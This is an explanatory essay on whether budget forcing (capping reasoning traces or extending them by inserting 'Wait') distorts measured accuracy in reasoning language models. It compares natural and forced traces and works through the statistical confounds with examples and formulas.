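# Natural and forced long reasoning: testing whether budget forcing distorts results on reasoning models

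## How reasoning length is controlled, and why the control may mislead

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. In this working, called the reasoning trace, the model tries approaches, checks results and corrects mistakes. A special symbol, the end-of-thinking marker, separates the trace from the final answer. Researchers measure the length of a trace in tokens, the word pieces that language models read and write. Traces run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

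In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) write the process as x → z → y, where the model draws a trace z given the question x, then an answer y given both. The scheme doesn't fix the length of z. The trace stops when the model samples the end-of-thinking marker, so length differs between questions, and usually between two runs on the same question. A trace that the model ends itself is called a natural trace.

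Researchers began studying reasoning length because longer reasoning seemed to improve results. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) to reason at length. OpenAI reported that o1's performance improved "with more time spent thinking", and a chart showed accuracy on a mathematics exam rising with the amount of computation used at answer time, usually called test-time compute. OpenAI did not explain how it had varied the thinking time, and other groups began trying to reproduce the curve with models they could inspect.

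### Budget forcing

In January 2025 one of those groups released s1-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The team took an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and trained it further on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. The team also introduced budget forcing, a way to set the length of a trace while the model is writing it. Yang (2026), one of the developers, restates the two-part procedure in *Continually Self-Improving AI*.

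The cap stops a reasoning trace early. Software counts tokens as the model generates them and, if the count reaches a chosen limit, inserts the end-of-thinking marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". The reasoning now looks finished, so the model gives its best answer so far.

The extension does the reverse. When the model produces the marker sooner than the experimenter wants, the software replaces it with the word "Wait" and lets the model continue from there. The software can do this several times. Ghosal and colleagues write this process as x → z₁ → z₂ → … → zₖ → y, where the model samples each new stretch of reasoning given the question, all the earlier stretches and the inserted words. Neither the cap nor the extension changes the model's parameters; they change only the text that the model is continuing. A forced trace is one whose length comes from a cap, an extension or both.

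"s1: Simple test-time scaling" illustrates the extension by asking a model how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". The model worked through the word, arrived at 2 and was about to stop. The software removed the end-of-thinking marker and added "Wait". The model then reread the word and corrected its answer to 3.

To test whether this helped in general, the team used three benchmarks that are common in research on reasoning length. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for the strongest US high-school students, with thirty questions a year across two papers. MATH-500 has 500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, graded from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing would score 25%. It includes only questions that both expert annotators answered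 correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

On AIME 2024, budget forcing took s1-32B from 50% to 57%. In questions, that is fifteen out of thirty against seventeen.

A difference of two questions is weak evidence because scores vary so much between runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models twenty times each, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, with AIME 2024 among the worst cases. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that the AIME 2025 accuracy of one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs) ranged from 30% to 70% between runs. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) treats a three-point gain from a single run as "usually noise". The s1 team ran its model at temperature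 0, so it always picked the most probable next token. This removes most of the randomness between runs, but it tests only one reasoning path per question, and another path might have led to a different answer.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined s1's published outputs question by question and found that adding "Wait" had inconsistent effects. Of two particular problems, the model solved only the first with one "Wait" and only the second with two. Accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth. In another example, the model was asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. It wrongly chose 9.11, corrected itself after one "Wait", and returned to 9.11 after a second. An experimenter who did not already know the answer could not have known when to stop.

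The developers also saw a limit. Yang reports that the gain on AIME flattened out at six suppressions, and that suppressing the marker too often sends the model into repetitive loops instead of further reasoning. Such a trace has many tokens, but the last part may contain little or no reasoning.

Budget forcing is still used, especially the cap. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested the cap on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. If the model reached a fixed budget without producing a readable answer, the experimenters kept its unfinished reasoning and inserted the end-of-thinking marker. With a budget of about 4,000 tokens, this raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 56.2 percentage points over ordinary generation. Much of that gain presumably comes from questions on which the model would otherwise have run out of room and scored nothing. The gain therefore shows that the cap is a practical way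 to get an answer from an unfinished trace, but it is little evidence of the quality of the reasoning.

### From wasted reasoning to harmful reasoning

Meanwhile, other researchers were asking whether reasoning models think too much, by which they at first meant that the models waste tokens. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview for the sum of 2 and 3 and got a response containing thirteen separate solutions, all arriving at 5. Across their mathematics benchmarks, when a response contained the correct answer at all, the first solution already had it in more than 92% of cases. They called this overthinking. Their objection was that the later solutions used more tokens and added hardly any accuracy, not that they led to wrong answers.

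"Overthinking" soon acquired a stronger sense, that of further reasoning that lowers the chance of a correct final answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which accuracy drops as reasoning gets longer, and distinguished their work from earlier studies that had treated overthinking as an efficiency problem. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses "harmful overthinking" for traces in which the model reaches the correct answer, keeps reasoning and then abandons it. The dispute about budget forcing concerns this stronger sense. The thirteen solutions to 2 + 3 are not evidence for either side, because extra reasoning can be wasteful without making the final answer less likely to be correct.

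Some of the evidence that long reasoning does harm comes from budget forcing, the method s1 introduced to show a benefit. Ghosal and colleagues applied it to three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For one pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% as the average reached 15,980. In a second experiment, they kept adding "Wait" until every trace had exactly the same length, up to 16,384 tokens, whether the question was a hard competition problem or grade-school arithmetic. Accuracy again fell as the budget grew. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used budget forcing both to cut reasoning short and to extend it. They also concluded that long reasoning can do harm, but raised the concern that the method itself might be producing the effect.

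On the curve from Ghosal and colleagues' first experiment, one point shows the model left alone. Every point to its left comes from a cap on thinking, and every point to its right comes from inserting "Wait" one or more times. The horizontal axis is labelled "thinking tokens" throughout, but the curve joins two different interventions at the point where the model would have stopped. Wu similarly points out that most of s1's apparent improvement with longer thinking comes from the capped side, where a tighter limit forces premature answers on more questions. That part of the curve shows the harm done by interrupting the model. Only the single unforced point bears directly on whether a model gains or loses when it thinks for longer on its own.

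### What would make the fall an artefact

Chatbot users can ask a model to think more or less, but they don't delete its end-of-thinking marker and put "Wait" in its place. OpenAI's o-series models had settings for low, medium and high effort, and Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool suggested phrases such as "think harder". With a requested budget like these, the model still produces the marker itself, and it may follow the budget only loosely. Gema and colleagues found a modest positive correlation between the number of tokens they requested and the number the model produced. In *Budget Internalization*, models that had not been trained on such cues largely ignored a budget stated in the prompt.

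A fall in accuracy under forcing could be an artefact, a result of how something is measured rather than of the thing itself. For example, some patients' blood pressure rises because a doctor is taking it. The reading is accurate, but the doctor would be wrong to assume that the patient's pressure is that high at home. Similarly, accuracy may truly have dropped to 70.3% in the run that Ghosal and colleagues describe, but we might still learn nothing from the drop about traces that grow long without forcing.

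In ordinary writing, "Wait" tends to come just before somebody finds a mistake, which is presumably why it worked on the raspberry question, where there was a mistake to find. If the working was already correct, the same word invites the model to look for an error that isn't there. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) forced one small distilled model through more rounds of continuation on AIME 2024, and accuracy steadily declined as the average trace grew from roughly 17,000 to 25,000 tokens. The paper similarly argues that models of this family already check their own work, so pushing them to continue encourages second-guessing, and the extra tokens "often overwrite useful partial work instead of extending it".

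That reading is plausible, but the decline could have another explanation. Perhaps 25,000 tokens is more than this model can use well, in which case it would do just as badly if it reached that length without being forced. Forced traces alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, because the extra length in every one of them comes from forcing.

We still need to know how the model behaves naturally, on the same kind of question, when nobody touches the marker. Gema and colleagues show one way to observe this. They ask for step-by-step work without mentioning a budget, sample five responses to each question and rank them by length, so any variation in length comes from the model. This behaviour is natural only for a particular prompt and particular sampling settings, and only if the model has enough room to finish. A trace that reaches the model's maximum length has been capped, even if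 no experimenter set the limit.

If natural traces lose accuracy as they lengthen, as forced ones do, people who let a reasoning model run until it stops on its own are sometimes paying extra for a worse answer, and a rule for stopping it sooner would save money and reduce errors. If only forced traces do, the practical lesson is only for experimenters, about when to append "Wait". A simple correlation between natural length and error won't show which explanation is right, because a model may write more on questions that are harder for it. Such correlations do exist. The s1 team saw accuracy fall with length when it resampled until traces fitted under a limit.

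Researchers have proposed comparing forced traces with natural ones of similar length from the same model. The comparison is meant to test whether accuracy falls, and correct answers turn into wrong ones, to the same extent when the model produces a long trace on its own as when software extends the trace.

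## What capping or extending a trace does to the model

A cap affects only the end of a reasoning trace, and an extension affects only what follows the point where the model would have stopped. The model receives a requested budget before it starts reasoning, so the request can change the whole trace. Researchers can also train a model to keep to a requested length, which changes the model itself. Each of these four controls can produce a different kind of false result.

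### A cap mixes early answers with natural ones

A cap leaves the model's own reasoning intact up to the cut, then makes the model answer where it would have kept working. To test how much of s1's curve this could explain, Wu capped three more models on the thirty AIME 2024 questions: Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from which the s1 team had made s1-32B; the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct; and DeepSeek-V3. The two Qwen models had no training on long reasoning traces. Wu started each model with a cap that fewer than 10% of its responses exceeded, then tightened it, usually halving it each time.

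All three models did better with looser caps, as s1 had. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solves few AIME problems at any cap, but its accuracy still rises as the cap loosens, much as s1's does. Such a rise is poor evidence that a model has learned to use long reasoning, because any model that needs some reasoning to solve a problem will do worse when that reasoning is cut short. Wu therefore attributes s1's curve mainly to the cap.

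The two Qwen models began to lose correct answers once the cap was about 100 tokens short of what they needed, but s1 could still answer some problems correctly with a third of its original output. Wu attributes s1's tolerance for shorter output to the repeated solutions that Chen and colleagues described.

Wu's caps differed slightly from s1's. Adding a hint at the end of the response did not make the models stop, so Wu changed the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) to require an answer without any reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B kept reasoning anyway, so Wu left it out of the test.

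There is a further difficulty in reading any capped curve. A cap does nothing to a trace that ends before reaching it. If a share p of traces end in time, then

accuracy at the cap = p × (accuracy of natural answers) + (1 − p) × (accuracy of forced answers).

As the cap loosens, p grows, and the total consists more and more of natural answers.

In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 15,377 responses from seven reasoning models on five multiple-choice benchmarks, then worked out what would have happened at various caps. If a response had finished within the cap, they kept its answer. Otherwise, they compared asking the original model to answer from the unfinished trace with giving that trace to Jev, a cheap model that picks an option without writing any reasoning.

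With a cap of 1,500 tokens, Jev's route was 4.1 percentage points more accurate over all questions. Both routes use the same answer when the model finishes within the cap, so they can differ only on questions where the cap cut the trace off. On those questions, Jev's route was 8.6 points more accurate.

| Cap (tokens) | Jev's lead, all questions (points) | Jev's lead, questions the cap cut (points) |
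|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.4 | 11.5 |
| 1,500 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| 4,000 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 8,000 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 16,000 | 0.2 | 3.1 |

At 8,000 tokens, the two routes still differed by 3.6 points on questions where the choice between them mattered, but so few of these questions were left that the total score made the routes look equally good. The total would hide most of the harm done by a cap in the same way.

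The share of responses that finish naturally also varies a great deal. With a cap of 1,500 tokens, 94% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's responses finished naturally on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and the other 6% were forced. On MedXpertQA, a much harder medical set, only 15% of Qwen3.8 Flash's responses finished naturally and 85% were forced.

The traces that a cap cuts are also a biased sample. On SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions sorted by difficulty, the 1,500-token cap lowered the models' scores by 1.6 points on easy questions, 4.6 on medium ones and 15.6 on hard ones, compared with letting them finish.

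A wrong answer after a cap doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning was wrong. Wang and colleagues gave Jev and the original models the same last thousand or so tokens before the cut, and Jev was still about 8 points more accurate. Some of that lead must come from Jev's own knowledge, since it answered 68.0% of questions correctly without seeing any trace. The method used to force an answer may also matter. For two of the seven models, the team inserted the end-of-thinking marker and the word "Answer:". For the other five, it sent a new request that included the unfinished reasoning and had thinking switched off. Jev's lead on cut questions was 12.8 points over the first two models and 6.9 over the other five, but because each method was used on different models, we can't tell whether the method or the models caused the difference.

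### A cap can also rescue a trace

A cap can raise accuracy as well as lower it. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) gave seven small open models programming tasks and up to 32,000 tokens for each response. On some combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the responses ran out of tokens while the model was still reasoning. These responses contain no program, so they count as wrong.

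The team's software found loops in 94% of the responses that hit the length limit. It took the last 64 characters of each trace, looked for an earlier copy, and reported a loop if the repeating stretch covered at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. But 99% of the responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still gave an answer had no loop.

The team then capped the reasoning at intervals of 4,000 tokens. With a moderate cap, CodeReason-7B, a model specialised for programming, scored almost 20 points higher than when it ran freely. As with Qwen3.5-4B earlier, much of the gain probably came from responses that would otherwise have had no answer, so it may not show that long reasoning damages the model's judgement.

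So the direction of the distortion depends on which traces the cap cuts. Cutting traces that are still making progress lowers accuracy at short lengths and makes long reasoning look more valuable than it is, while cutting traces that are looping raises accuracy at those lengths and makes long reasoning look more harmful than it is.

Natural traces can also loop, even though nobody has added "Wait" to them. Looping responses are very long and usually wrong, so if researchers count them as natural, accuracy at the greatest lengths will fall for a reason unrelated to models abandoning correct answers. Twist and colleagues always took the most probable next token, and they note that other sampling settings could change how often the models loop.

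### An extension adds a stretch that no natural trace has

An extended trace is a natural trace up to the point where the software removes the first end-of-thinking marker. The model generates the rest after it would otherwise have stopped. Natural traces contain no such reasoning because they end at the first marker.

Natural and extended traces differ even when they are the same length. Suppose one trace runs naturally to 8,000 tokens and software extends another from 4,000 to 8,000. At 4,000 tokens, the model still had something to work out in the natural trace but was about to give its answer in the extended one.

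Extending a trace can make the model add tokens but very little reasoning. Wu added "Wait" twice in a row to the responses of four models, running the thirty AIME questions three times. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 77.8% before the first "Wait" and the same after each one. It kept its answer after the first "Wait" in 89 of 90 cases (98.9%). Since accuracy didn't change, the one answer that did must have gone from one wrong answer to another.

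After the second "Wait", 55.6% of that model's responses repeated the previous response word for word. DeepSeek-V3 did so 86.7% of the time, and sometimes wrote that it would re-check its work and then copied it out again. Wu calls this fake reflection. The three other models gained 1.7 to 3.3 points over the two extensions, or at most three answers in ninety. Wu also raised the temperature, so that less probable words were sampled more often. The responses became more varied, but most of the models became much less accurate, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B still kept its answer 96.7% of the time after one "Wait".

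If a model has copied out its last response, we have learned little about what further thinking would have done, though a researcher who plotted these results against tokens might conclude that further thinking is useless.

Wu's test is mild because it used at most two extensions on these models and applied them only after each model had finished its response. Wu added "Wait" and sent the whole conversation back, whereas s1 replaced the marker inside the trace. The model had therefore already given a final answer, which may have made it more likely to keep that answer.

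Ghosal and colleagues extended traces much further. The rise from 82.2% to 87.3% and fall to 70.3% described earlier come from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of their three models, on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Without intervention, the model reasoned for only 385 tokens on average.

At the lowest point, the average trace was 15,980 tokens long, more than forty times its natural length. A small model would rarely write that much about a school arithmetic problem without being forced to, and if it did, I would suspect a loop. There may be hardly any natural traces to compare with that point, so it is hard to say what natural behaviour it should represent.

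One of the team's examples does look like harmful second-guessing. A man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. Left alone, the model calculated a profit of $70,000. After 5,000 tokens it still gave that answer, although it had repeatedly written that it thought it was making a mistake. By 12,000 tokens it had changed its answer to a loss of $10,000.

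A different kind of failure appeared in the experiment that gave every trace exactly the same length, in which the software stopped each trace as soon as it reached the target. Asked to simplify √242, the model correctly answered 11√2 with a target of 256 tokens. With a target of 2,048, the software stopped the trace just after the model had written "242 = 2 *", and the model answered 2. Although this was a test of longer thinking, the error looks like an effect of capping the trace. The fall in accuracy in that experiment may therefore combine the effects of capping and extending.

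### Could "Wait" simply make answers more scattered?

Ghosal and colleagues offer an explanation for why accuracy might rise and then fall. They imagine that answers are points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with mean μₘ and variance σₘ², where variance measures how widely they scatter. The reward for an answer is a second bell curve, with its peak at μᵣ and variance σᵣ². The average reward is then

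E[r] = 1/√(2π(σᵣ² + σₘ²)) × exp(−(μᵣ − μₘ)² / (2(σᵣ² + σₘ²))).

To find where this is greatest, write V for the summed variances, σᵣ² + σₘ², and D for the distance between the two means. Taking logarithms gives

ln E[r] = −½ ln(2πV) − D²/(2V),

and the derivative with respect to V is

−1/(2V) + D²/(2V²) = (D² − V)/(2V²).

This is positive when V is less than D² and negative when V is greater, so the average reward peaks when the summed variances equal the squared distance between the means.

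Suppose the distance is 3 and the reward's variance is 1. The average reward peaks when V = 9, so the model's own variance must be 8. If the model's variance is 0, meaning it always gives the same answer, the average reward is about 0.004. It rises to 0.030 at a variance of 1 and 0.081 at a variance of 8, then falls to 0.067 at 24 and 0.038 at 99.

The model's mean answer stays equally far from the right one throughout. Adding scatter raises the reward at first because some answers land near the right one, but lowers it later because many land far away on either side. If the mean answer is close to the right one (D² ≤ σᵣ²), any added scatter lowers the reward.

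From this, the team argues that the early gains from "Wait" are largely an illusion. The formula shows that a rise and fall could happen without any change in the quality of reasoning, but not that it did. It assumes that further thinking changes only the scatter. If the model found and corrected a mistake, as s1-32B did with "raspberry", its mean would move too. Arithmetic answers also differ from points on this line because a near miss earns no credit.

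The team found evidence that a model's answers become more scattered as its trace is extended. After each "Wait", they sampled several answers from the same trace and measured entropy, which is low when the model nearly always gives the same answer and high when it spreads its probability over many. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points, then to 3.0 as accuracy fell to 78.3%.

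The last figure, an entropy of 3.0, is hard to reconcile with a model that is right more than three-quarters of the time. With natural logarithms, about twenty equally likely answers would give that entropy. Perhaps the measure also reflects differences in how the model words the same answer.

More importantly, the team measured entropy only under extension. Answers became more varied as software repeatedly added "Wait", but the cause could be the interruptions rather than the length. To separate the two, the team would also have needed to measure entropy on natural traces of different lengths for the same question.

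### How strange is an inserted "Wait"?

The effect of the interruption may depend on whether the model writes "wait" on its own. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted the word in the output of many models solving MATH-500 problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote it 3.25 times per thousand tokens, so a 10,000-token trace would contain about thirty, and one more would hardly stand out.

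Other models write "Wait" much less often. Qwen3.8-27B, a recent model, wrote it 0.91 times per thousand tokens, and OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which more often opens sentences with "but" or "perhaps", wrote it only 0.2 times. Most models that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that did not use the word, almost never write it. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B wrote it four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens, while scoring 91.4% on the benchmark. Inserting "Wait" twice in one of its traces would add as many as it normally writes in more than a million tokens.

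The position of "wait" matters as well as its frequency. Kou and colleagues gave models partly finished solutions, some with an arithmetic error planted in the last steps. A version of OLMo-3, an open model that uses the word often, wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of cases with an error and 25.4% of cases without one. When that model writes "wait" on its own, the word is a fairly good sign of a recent error.

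Budget forcing breaks this connection because the software inserts "wait" whether the reasoning is right or wrong, so it could mislead even a model that often writes the word. However, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* that models usually recover from text inserted into their traces, although the traces can become much longer. Even so, results from R1's distilled models, which write "wait" constantly, may not carry over to models that rarely do.

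### Asking the model for a length

Asking the model to keep to a budget avoids both cutting the trace off abruptly and inserting a word the model didn't write. The trace therefore still counts as natural, although the request may have influenced all of it. The main risk is that researchers will treat the requested length as the actual length.

Twist and colleagues asked their seven models to use no more than 8,000 reasoning tokens. The request made a substantial difference only for OLMo3-7B, whose share of responses over the limit fell from 36% to 22%. Most of the others changed much less, and one went over the limit more often than before. So a graph of accuracy against requested tokens would have shown little about how actual length affects accuracy.

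The wording of a request for brevity can also affect accuracy. Qwen3-32B lost 17 to 19 points when the prompt asked it to be concise or to consider only a few key aspects of the task, but kept most of its accuracy when the prompt stated the 8,000-token limit. If accuracy falls after such a request, the shorter trace may be only part of the reason.

Commercial models mostly offer this kind of control. The DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models that Wang and colleagues used in autumn 2026 had a switch for turning thinking on or off. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had effort settings of none, low, medium and high. Some models also accept a thinking budget in tokens, which a provider could enforce with a cap the user does not see.

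An effort level does not fix output length either. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-6 Luna's average output rose from 559 tokens at low effort to 2,006 at high, and its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 88.1%. On MedXpertQA, the same change raised average output from 331 tokens to 924, while accuracy barely changed, from 53.4% to 53.0%. These results show no clear sign of harm, but the outputs are far shorter than the extended traces on which Ghosal and colleagues saw the steepest losses.

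### Training a model to keep to a length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, made requests more reliable by training a model to obey them. They started with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model, and added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each mathematics problem. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a response was

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − α × |requested length − actual length|,

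with α set at 0.0003. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens therefore cost 0.3, while a wrong answer cost 1. The resulting model is called L1-Exact. A second version, L1-Max, treats the request as a limit and earns more for a correct answer that uses fewer tokens.

The average trace length was within about 3% of the requested length on mathematics problems, but 20–40% off on other subjects. These errors are based on averages over a whole benchmark, so traces that are too long and too short can cancel out, and individual traces may be further off.

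The researchers compared L1 with budget forcing on the model they had started from. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher. Its accuracy also rose less steeply with the token allowance, with a slope of 0.24 against the logarithm of length, compared with 0.37 for budget forcing. This supports Wu's view that s1's curve rises largely because tighter caps spoil answers. However, L1 had also been trained to solve problems in few tokens, so the comparison doesn't measure that damage alone.

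L1 also reasons differently when it has more tokens to use. Words associated with checking and self-correction made up about twice as large a share of its 4,096-token outputs as of its 512-token ones. Long L1 traces therefore differ from short ones in more than length, which makes them more like natural long traces than extended traces are.

Training a model to control its reasoning length may also distort results. L1-Exact earns reward for reaching the requested length even if it could have solved the problem in half the tokens, so some of a long trace may be filler. Training also produces a new model, so results from L1 may not hold for the original model at the same length. Aggarwal and Welleck tested requests of up to 3,600 tokens, so their results don't show whether a model trained this way would lose accuracy at 16,000 tokens, the length to which Ghosal and colleagues extended their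 traces.

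## Accuracy by token range, and what it means for each kind of trace

The most direct way to compare forced traces with natural ones is to group both by length and compare their accuracy. The resulting table has a row for each token range, such as 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 8,000 to 10,000, with one column for natural traces and one for forced ones. The two columns measure different things, because the forced column covers the same questions in every row, while the natural column covers a different set in each.

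### Three kinds of accuracy

Suppose a researcher has a set D of questions and runs a model N times on each without intervening. Natural accuracy in a token range R is then

A_natural(R) = (number of correct traces with length in R) / (number of traces with length in R).

The traces in this calculation depend on where the model stops on its own. A question whose traces all end within 2,000 tokens contributes nothing to the range from 8,000 to 10,000, while a question on which the model always writes about 9,000 tokens contributes all N of its traces to that range.

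Forced accuracy at t tokens is

A_forced(t) = (1/|D|) × Σ_q c_q(t),

where |D| is the number of questions and c_q(t) is 1 if the model answers question q correctly when software makes its trace t tokens long, and 0 if it doesn't. Zhou and colleagues calculated this at 32 budgets, from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Every question counts once at every budget, so the mix of questions cannot change.

However, the budget t determines whether the software extends or caps each trace. At a budget of 8,000 tokens, it adds 6,000 tokens to a trace that the model would have finished in 2,000, and caps one that needed 20,000. As t rises, the software extends more traces and caps fewer.

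Accuracy under a token cap reflects the mixture of natural and forced answers described earlier if the model can finish before the cap. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) capped DeepSeek-R1 at budgets from 64 to 1,024 tokens on GSM8K but let it stop sooner if it had finished, so its results don't isolate forced accuracy. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* removed the natural answers in part of its study by cutting every trace at a given percentage of its own length. All the answers then come from unfinished reasoning, but a 50% cut can fall at 1,000 tokens on one question and 10,000 on another, so the results don't show accuracy for a particular token range.

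Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, used a third measure. They sampled ten natural responses to each question and sorted them from shortest to longest. If l_r^(q) is the length of the response at rank r for question q, and c_r^(q) is 1 or 0 for right or wrong, then

L_r = (1/|D|) × Σ_q l_r^(q) and Acc_r = (1/|D|) × Σ_q c_r^(q).

Rank 0 contains the shortest response to each question and rank 9 the longest. Each question contributes exactly one response to each rank, so every rank covers the same questions, as it would under forcing, but the traces are unaltered.

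The drawback is that responses of the same rank can differ in length. The longest of ten responses to an easy question may be shorter than the shortest response to a hard one, and L_r averages over both. A researcher therefore can't compare a curve of accuracy by rank with a forced curve to find the difference at 8,000 tokens.

Accuracy by rank also dilutes any effect of length, because questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong add the same amount to every rank. On MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview answered 5,354 of 7,500 questions correctly all ten times and 722 wrongly all ten times. Only the other 1,424, or 19%, can make the curve rise or fall, so a drop of 2 points in Acc_r means a drop of more than 10 points among those questions.

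### Selection by difficulty

In natural traces, accuracy falls as the token range gets longer whenever a model writes more on questions it is less likely to solve. Because of this selection by difficulty, the long ranges contain mostly hard questions, and their accuracy is low regardless of how length itself affects accuracy.

As problems get harder, accuracy can fall and output can grow very steeply. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on puzzles at graded levels of difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.8% to 5.7%, and three other models dropped from about 70–77% to 1% or less. Average output across the models grew from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000. If these results were pooled and sorted by length, accuracy would fall sharply as outputs got longer, and the puzzles' difficulty could account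 for the entire drop.

DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview evidently writes more when a question is harder, even when it makes no errors. Su and colleagues tested whether long responses might instead introduce errors, so that questions look hard only because the model wrote too much on them. They compared two sets of MATH questions that DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview always solved. It averaged 1,691 tokens on the questions that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also always solved, and 2,833 on those that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B sometimes missed. Errors cannot explain the extra length, because DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview made none on either set.

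The pattern weakened on questions that neither model ever solved. On MATH, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote an average of 6,500 tokens on these questions, compared with 7,387 on those that it never solved but the other model sometimes did. Selection by difficulty therefore does not necessarily put every hard question in the longest range. If a model stops early on questions it cannot solve, they lower accuracy in the shorter ranges and can hide part of a real decline in accuracy as traces get longer.

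### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, producing one natural trace for each. It gets 90% of the 100 easy questions and 40% of the 100 hard ones right regardless of trace length, so longer reasoning does not lower its accuracy. It finishes 80 of the easy traces and 30 of the hard ones in under 8,000 tokens, and the rest take more.

In the short range, we expect 80 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.4 = 84 correct answers from 110 traces, or 76.4%. In the long range, we expect 20 × 0.9 + 70 × 0.4 = 46 from 90, or 51.1%. Natural accuracy is 25 points lower in the long range because hard questions make up 78% of the long traces but only 27% of the short ones.

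If all 200 questions are forced to the same length and forcing is harmless, the forced curve is flat, with accuracy at (90 + 40)/200 = 65% for every budget. Accuracy by rank would also be flat at 65%, because length and correctness are unrelated among the traces for any one question.

Suppose instead that forcing a trace beyond 8,000 tokens makes a fifth of the otherwise correct answers wrong. Accuracy on forced traces above 8,000 tokens is then 65% × 0.8 = 52%.

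| Token range | Natural accuracy | Forced, if harmless | Forced, if it spoils a fifth above 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8,000 | 76.4% | 65% | 65% |
| Above 8,000 | 51.1% | 65% | 52% |

Natural and forced traces have similar accuracy in the long range (51.1% beside 52%), but for different reasons, so the match doesn't show that forced traces reproduce natural behaviour. Natural accuracy is low because of the questions in that range, while forced accuracy is low because of the intervention. Neither result is caused by the model reasoning worse when it reasons for longer without being forced.

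How closely forced accuracy matches natural accuracy depends on how many correct answers forcing spoils. If it spoiled a tenth of them, forced accuracy would be 58.5%, and if it spoiled a third, 43.3%. But with only 90 natural traces in the long range, a 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from roughly 41% to 61%. Forcing could spoil between about 6% and 37% of correct answers and still give a figure inside that interval.

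### Correcting for the mix of questions

*Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of error. The paper concerns the effect of using a particular mathematical concept, but the formula works equally well for length:

apparent effect = true effect + [Cov(length, difficulty) / Var(length)] × (change in accuracy per unit of difficulty).

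In the example, long traces and hard questions are coded 1, and short traces and easy questions are coded 0. The true effect is zero. The fraction in brackets equals the difference between the shares of hard questions in the two ranges, 0.778 − 0.273 = 0.505. Accuracy is 0.5 lower on hard questions than on easy ones, so the product is −0.5 × 0.505 = −0.2525, which accounts for the whole 25-point fall.

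The same paper uses a standard correction, which takes accuracy within each level of difficulty and then weights the levels by their share of the full question set:

adjusted accuracy in R = Σ_D P(correct | length in R, difficulty D) × P(D).

Easy and hard questions each make up half the set, so the adjusted accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% in both ranges, which removes the spurious fall.

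Real questions don't fall into two uniform groups. MATH-500 has five difficulty levels, but a model may still find one level-5 problem much harder than another, so some selection effect remains within each level. Researchers can instead estimate difficulty from the model's own success rate, as He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did in *To Think or Not to Think* when they sorted questions into hard, partially solvable and easy. That measure better reflects what the model finds difficult, but it raises the sceptic's worry again. If long reasoning does spoil answers to a question, the model's success rate on it drops, the researcher classes it as hard, and the correction for difficulty removes some of the harm it was supposed to reveal.

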